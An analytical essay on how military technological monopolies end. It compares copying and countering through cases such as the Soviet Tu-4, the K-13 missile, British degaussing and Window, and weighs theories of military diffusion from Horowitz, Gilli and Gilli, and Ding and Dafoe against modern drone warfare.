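Foreign Policy (2026) describes a soldier in a trench wearing video goggles who steers a commercial drone with a $500 payload into a $5 million tank. Such a drone is a precision-guided weapon whose human pilot serves as its image-guidance system. Because it also carries its own sensor, a few soldiers can do at short range what once required a reconnaissance-fire complex.

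Paul Scharre, head of the think tank Center for a New American Security, argues in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that this has ended an era of American superiority. The United States once had major leads in stealth and precision weapons, but it has none in cheap drones, which use commercial parts, or in AI, where Chinese models are only months behind. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. The American difficulty is partly organizational. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks in adopting AI. The US Air Force had developed a small weapon that searched for its own targets, but declined to buy it because it did not want to lose human oversight.

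Prices support Scharre's argument. By Watts's figures, a Tomahawk cruise missile cost about $1.4 million and a JDAM guided bomb about $27,000. Long-range cruise missiles therefore made up only 3 percent of the guided weapons used in four American air campaigns from 1991 to 2003. To use precision weapons in large numbers, a state needed aircraft that could survive close to the target. Iran's Shahed drone costs about $35,000 or less and flies more than 1,000 kilometres by itself. It is slow and carries a small warhead, but it gives a state without a strong air force an affordable way to hit distant targets.

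Iran used this ability during the 39 days of fighting that began on 28 February 2026. By Scharre's count, it launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Its attacks destroyed an E-3 radar aircraft worth $300 million and struck five refuelling aircraft and several ground radars. Defenders sometimes fired a $4 million Patriot missile at a single Shahed, and the United States used about half of its Patriots. Iran had little chance of winning an air battle, but it could do its opponent serious damage.

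But the two sides were far from equal. *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* (Boot, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month and that the United States fired more than 850 Tomahawks. The two allies also killed many of Iran's leaders, including the supreme leader, which required current intelligence on their locations. Most of the American losses that Scharre lists were at bases whose locations Iran already knew, whereas Iran's opponents could also find hidden or moving targets. Scharre is right that precision-guided munitions are now common, but the war is weak evidence that the American advantage in networks has disappeared.

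He also points out that Iran's government survived, kept its grip on the Strait of Hormuz and denied the United States its objectives. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) likewise concludes that air power failed, even with AI. But a state can have a large technological advantage and still not get what it wants, as the years of atomic monopoly showed. The cost advantage of drones may not last, since the American Merops interceptor costs about $15,000, less than half the usual estimate for a Shahed drone. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says that war is increasingly different but not everything has changed.

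The intervals below compare the United States with the Soviet Union and Russia. They cover guided bombs, counted from the first laser-guided ones, and networks that can find and quickly hit mobile targets on land.

| Interval | Guided bombs | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Test gap | About 7 years, from American combat trials in 1968 to the Soviet bombs of about 1975; both sides tested somewhat earlier | About 32 years, from the Assault Breaker tests of 1982 to the Russian rocket strike of 2014; about 41 if the rival must use long-range guided missiles |
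| Service gap | About 7 years, by the same dates | About 22 years, from the armed Predators of late 2001 to the Russian strike of March 2024; about 33 if the American network of 1991 counts |
| Parity gap | About 55 years, from 1968 to 2023, if Russia's converted glide bombs count as comparable; at least 58 if not | At least 25 years, from 2001 to the end of 2026; no rival has a network with comparable reach |
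| Countermeasure gap | About 24 years for satellite guidance, from 1999 to the jamming of 2023; at least 58 for laser guidance | At least 25 years; hiding and tunnels help, but no rival has largely neutralized the network |

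## How rivals ended monopolies by acquiring or countering the weapon

Rivals ended or eroded the monopoly in six of the seven cases, while the Byzantines lost Greek fire without a rival's help. The table below gives the main route in each case. For a rival, this is the route that supplied most of what it had lacked. Where a monopoly has not fully ended, the table gives the route rivals have taken so far. "Reinvention" includes rivals whose own engineers did most of the work, even if they knew another country had succeeded.

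| Case | Main route | Secondary route |
|---|---|---|
| Greek fire | Loss by the holder | Countermeasure, though only a partial one |
| All-big-gun battleship | Reinvention | Sale of turbine technology |
| Jet engine (Soviet Union) | Sale of the Nene and Derwent | Capture of German engines, and movement of German experts |
| Atomic bomb | Reinvention | Espionage |
| Quiet submarines | Reinvention | Espionage, and sale of milling machines |
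| Stealth aircraft | Reinvention | Espionage |
| Precision-guided weapons | Reinvention | Countermeasure: jamming of satellite guidance |

In five of the seven cases, rivals ended the monopoly mainly by reinventing the weapon. Neither espionage nor capture was the main route in any case, though some of these labels are debatable. For example, anyone who thinks the design was the hard part of the atomic bomb would label that case espionage, because of Klaus Fuchs's reports. Capture also looks less important than it should, because the seven cases leave out two famous weapons that the Soviet Union copied from captured specimens.

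### A bomber and a missile

The American B-29 bomber had pressurized cabins and remote-controlled guns. The programme cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The Soviet Union asked Washington for B-29s as wartime aid but did not get them. Then, in 1944, three B-29s made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews, and it kept the aircraft.

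In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to build an exact copy of the B-29 within two years. Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart, kept another for reference and left a third flying. They analysed some 105,000 parts, made 40,000 drawings and spread the work over more than 900 factories and institutes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, 23 months after the order. It became fully operational in 1948 and 1949, roughly four to five years after the B-29's first raid.

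Stalin insisted on an exact copy because one change tends to force others. A thicker skin adds weight, for instance, and the aircraft then needs more power and fuel. The copiers nevertheless had to depart from the original in several places:

- The B-29's skin was a sixteenth of an inch thick, and Soviet mills could not roll sheet to that size. Tupolev used sheets of 0.8 to 1.8 millimetres, depending on the strength each part needed, and kept the total weight within 1 percent of the target.
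- The engines were a Soviet type descended from American ones that Soviet factories had built under licence. They overheated at first, as the B-29's had.
- Soviet 23-millimetre cannon replaced the American machine guns.
- Soviet industry could not make such large tyres, so agents bought them on the war surplus market in the West.

Soviet engineers reproduced the computerized gun-aiming system, which Western observers had thought beyond them. They also copied a repair patch on the fuselage, mainly so that the secret police could not accuse them of disobeying Stalin.

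Copying the B-29 probably saved the Soviet Union the most time on electronics. Tupolev believed his own bomber project, which Stalin cancelled, would have outperformed the B-29, but it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. The Soviet Union eventually had 845 Tu-4s, as the copies were called. They could reach New York or Chicago only on one-way missions, and the losses of American B-29s over Korea showed that the Tu-4 was already obsolete.

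The other captured weapon was the Sidewinder, a small American air-to-air missile that homes in on the heat of an aircraft's engine. Young (2021), in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"*, dates its first successful firing to September 1953 and its full deployment on aircraft carriers to July 1956. In September 1958 Taiwanese pilots fired Sidewinders at Chinese MiG-17s. One missile lodged in a MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. China passed what it recovered to the Soviet Union but delayed handing over the heat-seeking sensor.

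Missilery.info dates the first launches of the Soviet copy, the K-13, to March 1959, six months after the battle. Series production began in February 1960, and the air force adopted an improved version in March 1962. The American historian Ron Westrum writes that the Soviet Union also obtained plans from a Swedish spy, Stig Wennerström, but the known Soviet accounts mention only the missiles from China.

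The K-13, the Soviet copy of the American Sidewinder missile, had a less effective motor because Soviet industry could not reproduce the American solid-fuel one. Two rival institutes designed new heat sensors based on the American design. The mass-produced version took 22 seconds to get ready to fire, twice as long as the original version, because it was simplified to make it easier to manufacture. Soviet designers' own experimental missiles had been larger, more complicated and less reliable. Gennady Sokolovskiy, later a chief engineer in Soviet missile design, called the Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology".

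The Bulgars who captured Greek fire in 812 had no organization comparable to Tupolev's. Tupolev had designed large aircraft before the war, and Soviet pilots were flying American medium bombers. His engineers knew what each part of the B-29 was for, so they could find a substitute for any part they could not make. They could also learn almost everything they needed by measuring the bomber, while nobody in the ninth century could analyse a fuel. The Soviet Union also had an urgent use for the bomber, whereas the Bulgars had no such use for Greek fire.

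### Demonstration, theft and sale

Brow's idea of a "demonstration point" suggests that showing a weapon in action itself transfers technology. As a hypothetical example, suppose a weapon would be worth 300 to a government and a programme to build it would cost 100. If the government sees a 20 percent chance of success, the programme's expected value is 60, less than its cost, so the government does not start it. If a rival's test raises that estimate to 80 percent, the expected value rises to 240 and the government goes ahead. Stalin ordered his crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, although his spies had been reporting on the bomb for years.

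A demonstration can also show rivals which design is worth building. The US Navy's weapons bureaus had rejected heat-seeking missiles in favour of large radar-guided ones, and according to Young, a small team at a desert test station developed the Sidewinder despite attempts to cancel it. After 1958, Soviet designers knew that the small missile worked. But a demonstration helps much less when the hard part is making the weapon. Enemies of the Byzantines saw Greek fire used for four centuries, and China fielded its first stealth aircraft 26 years after F-117s bombed Baghdad.

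The common claim that theft saves time only for states that could already build the weapon is right about states without a huge arms industry, but among states that have one, those furthest behind may gain the most. The best numbers come from a 1985 assessment, cited by Cheung and colleagues, in which the CIA judged that stolen Western technology could shorten a Soviet weapons project by up to two years if the project was well advanced, and by up to five if it was at an earlier stage. Theft therefore seems to help most when most of the work remains. These are maximum figures, and the CIA took its evidence from Soviet documents, whose writers may have wanted to impress their superiors. All of the projects also belonged to a country with a huge arms industry.

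Sale is not always the fastest route, even though the buyer can get training along with the specimens. The MiG-15 prototype flew a year after the first Nenes arrived, while the K-13 took only six months from capture to first launch. A missile is simpler than a fighter, however, so this does not prove that capture is faster.

Training does not guarantee a fast copy either. China received far more training with the Spey than the Soviet Union did with the Nene, yet took much longer to copy the engine. Training probably helps most when the seller wants the buyer to succeed and the buyer wants to learn, as in 1941, when Britain sent Whittle's engineers to the United States with his engine.

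### The magnetic mine

A captured specimen can also help a rival defeat a weapon. In the autumn of 1939 Germany laid mines on the seabed around Britain that exploded when a steel ship passed overhead. The earth's magnetic field magnetizes a ship's hull, and each mine contained a needle that swung when the hull came near, closing an electric circuit. Britain had laid magnetic mines off Belgium in 1918, so it understood the principle. But according to Vernon Link, naval experts knew they could not develop an effective counter without learning the German mine's magnetic settings.

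Simpson's *How Britain Beat Germany's Magnetic Sea Mines* recounts that the navy examined more than 200 mines that October and November, but all of them were ordinary contact mines. On the night of 22 November, a German seaplane under fire dropped two magnetic mines onto mudflats at Shoeburyness, in the Thames Estuary. In their hurry, the crew had not activated a device meant to blow up anyone who moved the mine. The next day a naval officer, John Ouvry, removed the detonators from one of them while a colleague watched from a safe distance so that he could learn from any fatal mistake. Time's *World War* reported that within days Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain said in a speech that Britain knew the mine's secret, which gave Germany early warning that it would need new types.

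The navy's first attempts to explode the mines from a distance were clumsy. Two wooden ships towed bar magnets between them, but the magnets kept sticking together. An electromagnet on a barge worked, but the explosion sank the barge. A bomber carrying a magnetic ring 51 feet across had to fly so low that one explosion threw it upward.

The "Double L" sweep worked much better. Two non-magnetic ships sailed 200 yards apart, each trailing one long and one short cable with electrodes, and sent pulses of current through the seawater. The resulting magnetic field cleared about ten acres at a time. The sweep exploded its first mine on 10 February 1940, 11 weeks after Ouvry's work, and had disposed of 300 by the end of June.

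The navy also protected the ships themselves by degaussing them. A copper cable around the hull carried a current whose magnetic field opposed the ship's own. A ship's field weakens roughly with the cube of distance, so cancelling 90 percent of it divides the distance at which the ship triggers a mine by about 2.2, the cube root of ten. A ship that would have set off a mine 30 metres below could then pass safely over any mine more than 14 metres down. For small ships without enough electric power, workers used an external cable to remove most of the magnetism for up to six months. In five months Britain fitted 2,000 ships with their own cables and treated another 1,000 with external ones.

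Britain could move so quickly because of earlier research. According to The Engineer's *November 1945*, it had studied the magnetism of ships while developing its own mines, and this work prepared the way for degaussing. Britain could have been even better prepared. *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters* quotes a 1919 official report that urged experiments on destroying magnetic mines, and in 1939 the government cut the funding for a special ship for this work.

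Mines had sunk about 430,000 tons of shipping around Britain by the end of March 1940, but they were never again as dangerous as in those first months. Germany had prepared magnetic sweeping before the war, which Simpson argues saved it from British mines. But the 263 mines that British aircraft laid in April and May 1940 sank 24 ships, so the protection was far from complete.

### Window

"Window" was the British code name for strips of metal foil that aircraft dropped to confuse radar. A strip half as long as the radar's wavelength gives a strong echo for its size. As it tumbles, its average radar cross-section is about 0.15λ², where λ is the wavelength. Germany's Würzburg radars, which directed guns and night fighters, used waves of about 54 centimetres. A 27-centimetre strip had an average cross-section of about 0.044 square metres, and a bundle of 2,000 strips had a cross-section of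 up to 87 square metres, comparable to that of a heavy bomber. If each crew dropped a bundle every minute or so, the radar operators could no longer pick out the aircraft.

British scientists had shown by spring 1942 that the strips worked, and German engineers, who called them Düppel, found the same around that time. Both governments held the strips back because an enemy who found a few in a field could easily work out their purpose and cut more. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, stopped the research to prevent leaks, so German engineers did little to prepare their radars for such an attack.

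By mid-1943 Britain was flying far more bombing sorties than Germany. If radar-jamming strips saved four aircraft in every 100 sorties, a force flying 5,000 sorties a month would save 200 aircraft and one flying 500 would save 20. The larger force would therefore gain more even if its enemy copied the idea immediately.

British crews first dropped Window, strips of metal-coated paper that confused German radar, over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. They lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5 percent, compared with about 6 percent on earlier Hamburg raids. Germany adapted within months. Some of its fighter pilots hunted by eye in the light of fires and searchlights, while ground controllers guided others into the bomber stream by radio. New airborne radars used waves more than three metres long, which the short strips hardly affected. In March 1944, a raid on Nuremberg cost Britain 95 of 795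 bombers.

Britain lost well over 1,000 bombers during the roughly 15 months it held Window back, and the strips would have saved some of them. The secrecy also protected less than British leaders thought, since Germany already had the idea. But Germany was still bombing British cities in 1942, and British leaders could not have known that Göring would hold the strips back too.

### Copying compared with countering

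| Response | Clock starts | First working version | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the Nene | First delivery, December 1946 | 12 months, with a bought engine | 34 months |
| Copying the B-29 | First landing, July 1944 | 34 months | About 4 to 5 years |
| Copying the Sidewinder | Recovery, September 1958 | 6 months | About 3½ years |
| Countering the magnetic mine | Recovery, November 1939 | 1 week for a crude sweep, 11 for a good one | About 6 months |
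| Countering Window | First use, July 1943 | A few weeks | About 6 months |
| Jamming the Excalibur shell | First use in Ukraine | Unknown | 6 weeks |

In these examples, the countermeasures took weeks or months to come into wide use, while the copies took about three to five years. Countermeasures usually required fewer resources too. Copying the B-29 occupied much of the Soviet aircraft industry, whereas Window was little more than foil and paper. Degaussing required more than Window, because Britain had to treat thousands of ships and drew on its strategic stock of copper, but it did not need a new industry.

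The comparison is biased, because it includes only weapons that someone managed to counter. No one has found a defence against a large nuclear attack in 81 years, or a reliable way to neutralize stealth aircraft in 37. The weapons that rivals countered quickly each depended on a single signal: the magnetic mine on a ship's magnetic field, the Würzburg radar on its echo, and the Excalibur shell on satellite signals. A rival could weaken that signal, imitate it or drown it out. Stealth aircraft and quiet submarines are much harder to counter, because the defender has to find a signal that the designers have tried to remove.

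Knowing a weapon well enough to copy it can also help a rival avoid it. The Sidewinder hit about 60 percent of the time in tests and in its first battles, but only 10 to 15 percent of the time over North Vietnam by 1968. Young writes that North Vietnamese pilots knew its specifications from Soviet espionage and turned sharply when they saw a launch. The hit rate was also low because American pilots often fired from bad positions, ground crews damaged missiles through rough handling, and heat from the ground interfered with the sensors.

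### Hiding a weapon or showing it

A secret weapon cannot influence a rival who has never heard of it, but revealing it may help the rival defeat it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) introduces this problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine to deter a nuclear attack but fails to deter one because it does not announce the machine in time.

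Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that a long peacetime competition can give states reason to reveal such weapons, because doing so may bring political influence for years without fighting. Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal them. Green and Long expect states to reveal a capability more readily if it can be duplicated, presumably because losing it then does less harm, and if the rival may be unable to respond. Their main evidence is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, which they present as confirming both predictions. A single in-depth case can show that the theory is plausible, but not how often it holds.

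Britain's secrecy about Window also fits the theory. Britain had nothing to gain by announcing the foil strips, because they would not have frightened anyone and Germany could respond quickly. Keeping them secret gave Britain the advantage of surprise when it finally used them.

Replying in *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) objects that a state can reveal part of a capability and hide the rest. A navy, for example, can show that it can hit ships from a certain distance while hiding how the missile works. He also warns that a weapon may perform badly if secrecy keeps its users from practising with it. Göring's ban on research did similar harm. Holmes cites Henry Kissinger's idea that deterrence is the product of capability, will and the opponent's belief in both, so without that belief even a powerful weapon does not deter.

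In another reply in *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the risk that technology will spread. The Soviet copies suggest that this risk depends heavily on what the holder reveals. An announcement mainly shows rivals that a weapon works, while a specimen can give a capable industry most of the design.

States can also reveal weapons to mislead. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a rival with an incomplete picture of a new weapon may waste money defending against it. Jensen adds in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* that in a crisis a state may reveal a secret capability as a substitute for military action, to make brinkmanship less risky or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. But a rival's response can create new problems. The United States cancelled its fast, high-flying B-70 bomber in 1961, but the Soviet Union still built the MiG-25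 interceptor, partly to counter it. American analysts overestimated the MiG-25, and the US Air Force demanded a more capable and expensive fighter, the F-15, partly to match it.

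## Adoption-capacity theory and its rivals

By 1942 every navy knew that aircraft from carriers could sink battleships, yet few countries have ever built a fleet around carriers. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain such cases. According to the theory, a new way of fighting spreads more slowly the more it costs and the more armed forces have to reorganize to use it. Other scholars put more weight on competition between states, the complexity of modern weapons or the strength of civilian industry.

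### Money and organization

Adoption-capacity theory covers major changes in how armed forces fight, not just new equipment. After one state demonstrates such a change, others can adopt it, look for a countermeasure, form alliances or stay neutral. Horowitz predicts their choices from two requirements for adopting the change.

The first, financial intensity, is the amount of resources a state must mobilize to adopt the innovation. It depends mainly on the cost per unit, but is also higher for purely military technology, which civilian firms do not already make.

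The second is organizational capital, a military's ability to change its doctrine, education and training. Nobody can observe this directly. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* describes the three indicators Horowitz uses instead:

- **Critical task focus** is how broadly a military defines its job. The US Army in Vietnam equated its job with applying firepower, which made it slow to learn counterinsurgency. Horowitz judges this from internal documents.
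- **Experimentation** is how much a military spends on trying out new methods, which he takes from budgets.
- **Organizational age** is the time since a change of regime or defeat in a major war. In an old organization, more people owe their rank to existing methods and can block new ones.

He estimates the organizational capital an innovation requires by looking at how much the first state to introduce it had. A state that meets both requirements should succeed if it tries to adopt the innovation, and one that falls short may try and fail.

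| Money needed | Reorganization needed | Horowitz's example | Who adopts | What others do | Advantage of moving first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Aircraft carriers | A few rich states with flexible militaries | Ally with a holder, counter the weapon or drop out | Large and long |
| High | Low | Nuclear weapons | Mostly rich states | Often ally with a nuclear power | Large, but shorter |
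| Low | High | Suicide bombing | Young, flexible organizations | Established organizations keep their old methods | Long, and open to weak actors |
| Low | Low | None | Almost anyone who wants to | Few need an alternative | Short |

Horowitz rates battleships, his other main case, as medium in both financial cost and the organizational change they require. In general, expensive innovations strengthen states that are already powerful, while cheap ones that require reorganization can help newcomers overtake them.

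The reviewer objects that organizational capital is so loosely defined that the argument can become circular, with a state judged to have had enough because it succeeded. An old organization may also have survived because it adapts well. Estimates of the requirement based on the first mover also depend on who happened to be first. If an old organization had invented suicide bombing, the tactic would have appeared to suit old organizations.

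### Aircraft carriers

Britain's HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, joined the fleet in September 1918. The United States and Japan both had carriers by the end of 1922, so the ship itself spread in about four years. Learning to fight with carriers took much longer. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves*, the three navies had similar technological opportunities between the wars, but the British navy struggled to adapt its command structure and doctrine.

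Britain fell behind the United States and Japan in carrier aviation between the world wars partly because the Royal Air Force controlled its naval aircraft for most of that period. British carriers also operated fewer aircraft because crews usually stowed each one in the hangar before the next landed, whereas American crews parked them on deck during landings. American officers also had a strong tradition of testing ideas in war games and exercises. Japan went furthest in grouping its carriers, and in December 1941 it sent six of them to attack Pearl Harbor with about 350 aircraft.

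In *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier*, Hone, Friedman and Mandeles examine why the British navy developed three important improvements before the American navy did. These were the steam catapult, an optical landing aid and the angled deck, which lets a pilot who misses the arresting wires take off again without hitting parked aircraft. But by the time they appeared, after the Second World War, Britain could no longer afford a carrier fleet on the American scale. The main obstacle to British carrier power had been organizational in the 1930s and was financial by the 1950s, which fits a theory that adoption requires both organizational capacity and money.

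The American willingness to experiment explains the difference better than organizational age does. The US Navy had not lost a major war or lived through a change of regime, so by Horowitz's measure it was about as old as the British navy.

Most other navies dropped out, relied on an ally or invested in submarines and anti-ship missiles. The United States now has 11 large nuclear-powered carriers and France has one. China commissioned its third carrier, and its first with catapults, in November 2025. The reviewer objects that Horowitz counts a state as an adopter only if it has a supercarrier with a full group of escorts, which excludes France's Charles de Gaulle. With a lower threshold, more states would count as adopters and the American advantage would look shorter.

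### The test on terrorist groups

Horowitz's main statistical test concerns suicide bombing. A bomb costs about $150, so money should not stop any group from adopting the tactic. But a group must recruit people willing to kill themselves, train them differently and accept the loss of a member in every attack. If the theory is right, young groups should find this easier than old ones with settled methods.

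In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz examined 233 groups that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Of these, 41 had used suicide bombing. He used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic of a group changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome.

Among religiously motivated groups, each additional year of age lowered the odds of adoption by about 10 percent. Their estimated probability of adopting was 50 to 60 percent in their first five years, 27 percent at 15 years and 15 percent at 22. For other groups, the probability never exceeded 7.5 percent in the first five years, and age made no significant difference.

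Groups with links to al-Qaeda were also more likely to adopt suicide bombing. Al-Qaeda itself had money, weapons and committed members in the 1990s, but it still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that had made the tactic famous. This suggests that even a cheap weapon can require tacit knowledge.

Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the data in *The spread of military innovations* and concluded that the case does not support Horowitz's theory once they correct problems in his research design. They later defended this conclusion in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

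The Gillis' main objection is to how Horowitz measured age. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, even if the group had dissolved long before. A group that existed only in 1983 therefore counted as 23 years old and one that existed only in 2005 as one year old, although neither had had time to become bureaucratic. Also, 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when every new group knew about the tactic. The Gillis proposed size as a better measure of inflexibility. They found that larger groups were as likely or more likely to adopt the tactic, whereas the theory predicts that they would be less likely.

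Horowitz replied that the important distinction is between groups formed before suicide bombing appeared in the early 1980s and those formed after, because the older groups already had settled habits. He called size irrelevant to his theory and ran new tests that left out groups that had ended before 1987. The Gillis answered that a founding date still does not separate a group's flexibility from its exposure to suicide bombing. A group active from 1977 to 1987 saw few suicide attacks that it could imitate, while one active from 1987 to 1997 saw many. They also found a footnote in which Horowitz had suggested that large groups might be less likely to adopt.

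The Gillis instead argue that groups turn to suicide bombing when ordinary attacks cannot reach well-protected targets. They measured protection by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army and found that adoption was more common where this ratio was higher. When they included this measure, the key variable in adoption-capacity theory was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz objected that most suicide bombers attack fixed targets such as police stations, and that a count of armoured vehicles does not measure how well a state guards such targets.

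Each side is right to criticize the other's measure. A founding date cannot distinguish a flexible group from one that formed when the tactic was common, and armoured vehicles are a crude proxy for guarded buildings. The carrier case, though only one case, therefore supports Horowitz's theory better than the statistics do.

### Imitation and complexity

In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states competing for security tend to copy the most successful military powers, because states that don't copy them suffer. Robert Farley writes in *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US Through Intellectual Property Theft Doomed?* (The Diplomat, 2019) that scholars in this tradition have long assumed that military technology spreads fairly smoothly among great powers. Some also believe in an "advantage of backwardness", where latecomers catch up cheaply by using the leader's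 research.

Gilli and Gilli dispute this in their 2019 article on why China had not caught up. They argue that imitating the best weapons has become much harder since about 1870, because weapons have become far more complex and more of the knowledge behind them is tacit. As evidence, they compare Germany's quick response to Dreadnought with China's slow response to the F-22.

Complexity makes weapons harder to build reliably. Suppose, for illustration, that each critical part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a defect, and that any such defect makes the weapon fail. A weapon with 1,000 critical parts would work about 90 percent of the time, and one with 10,000 only 37 percent. Getting back to 90 percent would require making defects ten times rarer. Parts can also interact badly, and ten parts form 45 pairs while 1,000 form almost half a million. Mauro Gilli told Franz-Stefan Gady of The Diplomat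 that even a perfect component may corrode because of the metal next to it. Stolen designs may leave out such problems or the production steps that avoid them.

Political scientists most often objected that a determined state will find a way to acquire the technology. Gilli replied that determination cannot replace experience. He pointed out that China had spent more than $20 billion on fighter engines in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. China has since put its own engines into its main fighters, so determination and money did work, but only after decades.

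### Farley's objections

Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh replied to the Gillis in *International Security* in autumn 2019. Farley agreed with much of their argument but set out his objections in "From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth," in *The Diplomat*.

He objected to comparing Dreadnought with stealth aircraft because the ship mostly reused existing technology. The Gillis answered in The Diplomat that their theory is about change over 150 years, and that growing complexity outweighs differences between types of innovation. They added that the F-22 also built on existing technology, combining improved versions of the stealth, engines and electronics of earlier American aircraft.

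This answer leaves a larger problem with the comparison, which is that the imitators had different resources. Germany was one of the world's leading industrial countries when it copied Dreadnought, while China was still poor when it began its stealth fighter. Part of the difference in speed must come from the imitators rather than the weapons, but two cases are too few to show how much.

Farley also pointed out that many important weapons are much easier to make than a stealth fighter. He thinks the spread of cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and even nuclear weapons depends mostly on what governments choose to fund. He noted that the Gillis had paid little attention to export controls, patents and the legal arms trade, in which a seller may teach the buyer how to make the weapon. The Soviet purchase of British jet engines supports him on the arms trade, though China's experience with the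 Spey shows that a willing seller is not enough.

Drones have strengthened Farley's case. In the interview with Gady, Mauro Gilli recalled that experts had expected drones to spread quickly between 2012 and 2016, and said that this debate had "almost completely faded away". He thought reliable drones were hard to develop and needed communications networks that most countries lacked. Ukraine now makes drones by the million, most of them far simpler than the aircraft he had in mind. Even if a weapon is too complex for rivals to copy, its owner is still exposed to a rival that finds a simpler weapon good enough.

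Farley's last objection was that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied in The Diplomat that second place may be worth little when aircraft and submarines must evade steadily improving sensors. A few badly tightened fasteners on a fighter, or small dimples in a submarine's hull, can make it detectable. This is a fair point about a war with the United States, but a second-best stealth fighter could still give China an advantage over its neighbours.

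### Electricity and general-purpose technologies

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that research on military innovation focuses too much on individual weapons. They think general-purpose technologies such as steam engines, electricity and computers have changed war more. These technologies keep improving, have many uses across the economy and need related inventions before they deliver most of their benefits.

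Ding and Dafoe call the effect of a general-purpose technology on armed forces a "general-purpose military transformation". They expect it to take decades and to favour militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry with many people skilled in the technology. Other scholars had suggested that technologies developed by civilian firms would spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak states, an effect Horowitz considered possible for AI. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a single application, such as one electric generator, is not the same as adopting the technology throughout a military.

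Their main evidence is the history of electricity. Industrial generators appeared in the 1870s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American factories in 1899. By 1919 they supplied 55 percent. Armed forces were also slow to adopt electrical technology. The British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half of its battle fleet could fire all its heavy guns together from a central position. The US Navy took about 15 years to adopt radio fully, partly because senior officers feared losing authority over their ships. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

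Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test the importance of civilian industry. Russia jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, and its armed forces trained specialists and tried to build a domestic electrical industry. But it had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned Russian marching orders from Russian radio messages and took about 100,000 prisoners.

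Russia might have lagged behind Britain in electrical equipment simply because it was poor or badly organized, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which depended less on a broad range of civilian skills. They find that Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrical equipment. It had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, and the best were as good as foreign ones.

The submarine comparison is weakened by the difference in fleet size, since Britain had 88 submarines, almost five times as many as Russia. Russian submarines also used electric motors and depended on German engines, so they had some of the same problems as the rest of Russia's electrical equipment. There is strong evidence that electrification was slow, but the evidence that civilian industry decided who benefited comes mainly from one pair of countries.

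### The theories against the seven cases

The verdicts below are judgements, and a defender of any theory could dispute some of them.

| Case | Waltz: rivals imitate | Horowitz: money and organization | Gilli and Gilli: complexity | Ding and Dafoe: civilian skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek fire | Misses: no proven copy in 430 years | Misses: Arab states had money and fleets | Too early, though tacit knowledge fits | Not covered |
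| All-big-gun battleship | Fits: three rivals within four years | Fits: rich navies followed | Fits | Partly: electrical fire control helped |
| Jet engine | Fits the Soviet Union, not China | Partly: does not explain China's delay | Fits | Not covered |
| Atomic bomb | Partly: many capable states abstained | Partly: some poor states succeeded | Partly: copying became easier | Not covered |
| Quiet submarines | Partly: the copy took about 18 years | Partly | Fits, though Soviet designers started late | Not covered |
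| Stealth aircraft | Misses the Soviet Union | Partly: rich rivals were still slow | Fits, though China started late | Not covered |
| Precision-guided weapons | Fits bombs, not networks | Fits: bombs were easier to adopt than networks | Fits networks, not cheap drones | Fits networks |

Waltz's expectation fits best where a strong rival feels threatened and has the necessary industry, as Germany did in 1906 and the Soviet Union did in 1945. Other cases require additional explanations. The Soviet Union may have had less use for stealth aircraft, and Germany and Japan may not have needed the bomb because they had American protection. Both explanations are plausible, but if every failure to copy is explained by a lack of need, no case could refute the theory.

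Horowitz's theory explains the contrast between guided bombs and the networks that direct them especially well. It does worst on jet engines. An air force can fit a better engine without changing how it fights, so the theory predicts that a country with China's money would copy one fairly quickly. The obstacle was in the foundries, but Horowitz's concept of organizational capital covers only the military, not the firms that supply it. Extending the concept to factory skills would let the theory explain both jet engines and Greek fire, but would also bring it close to the Gillis' argument.

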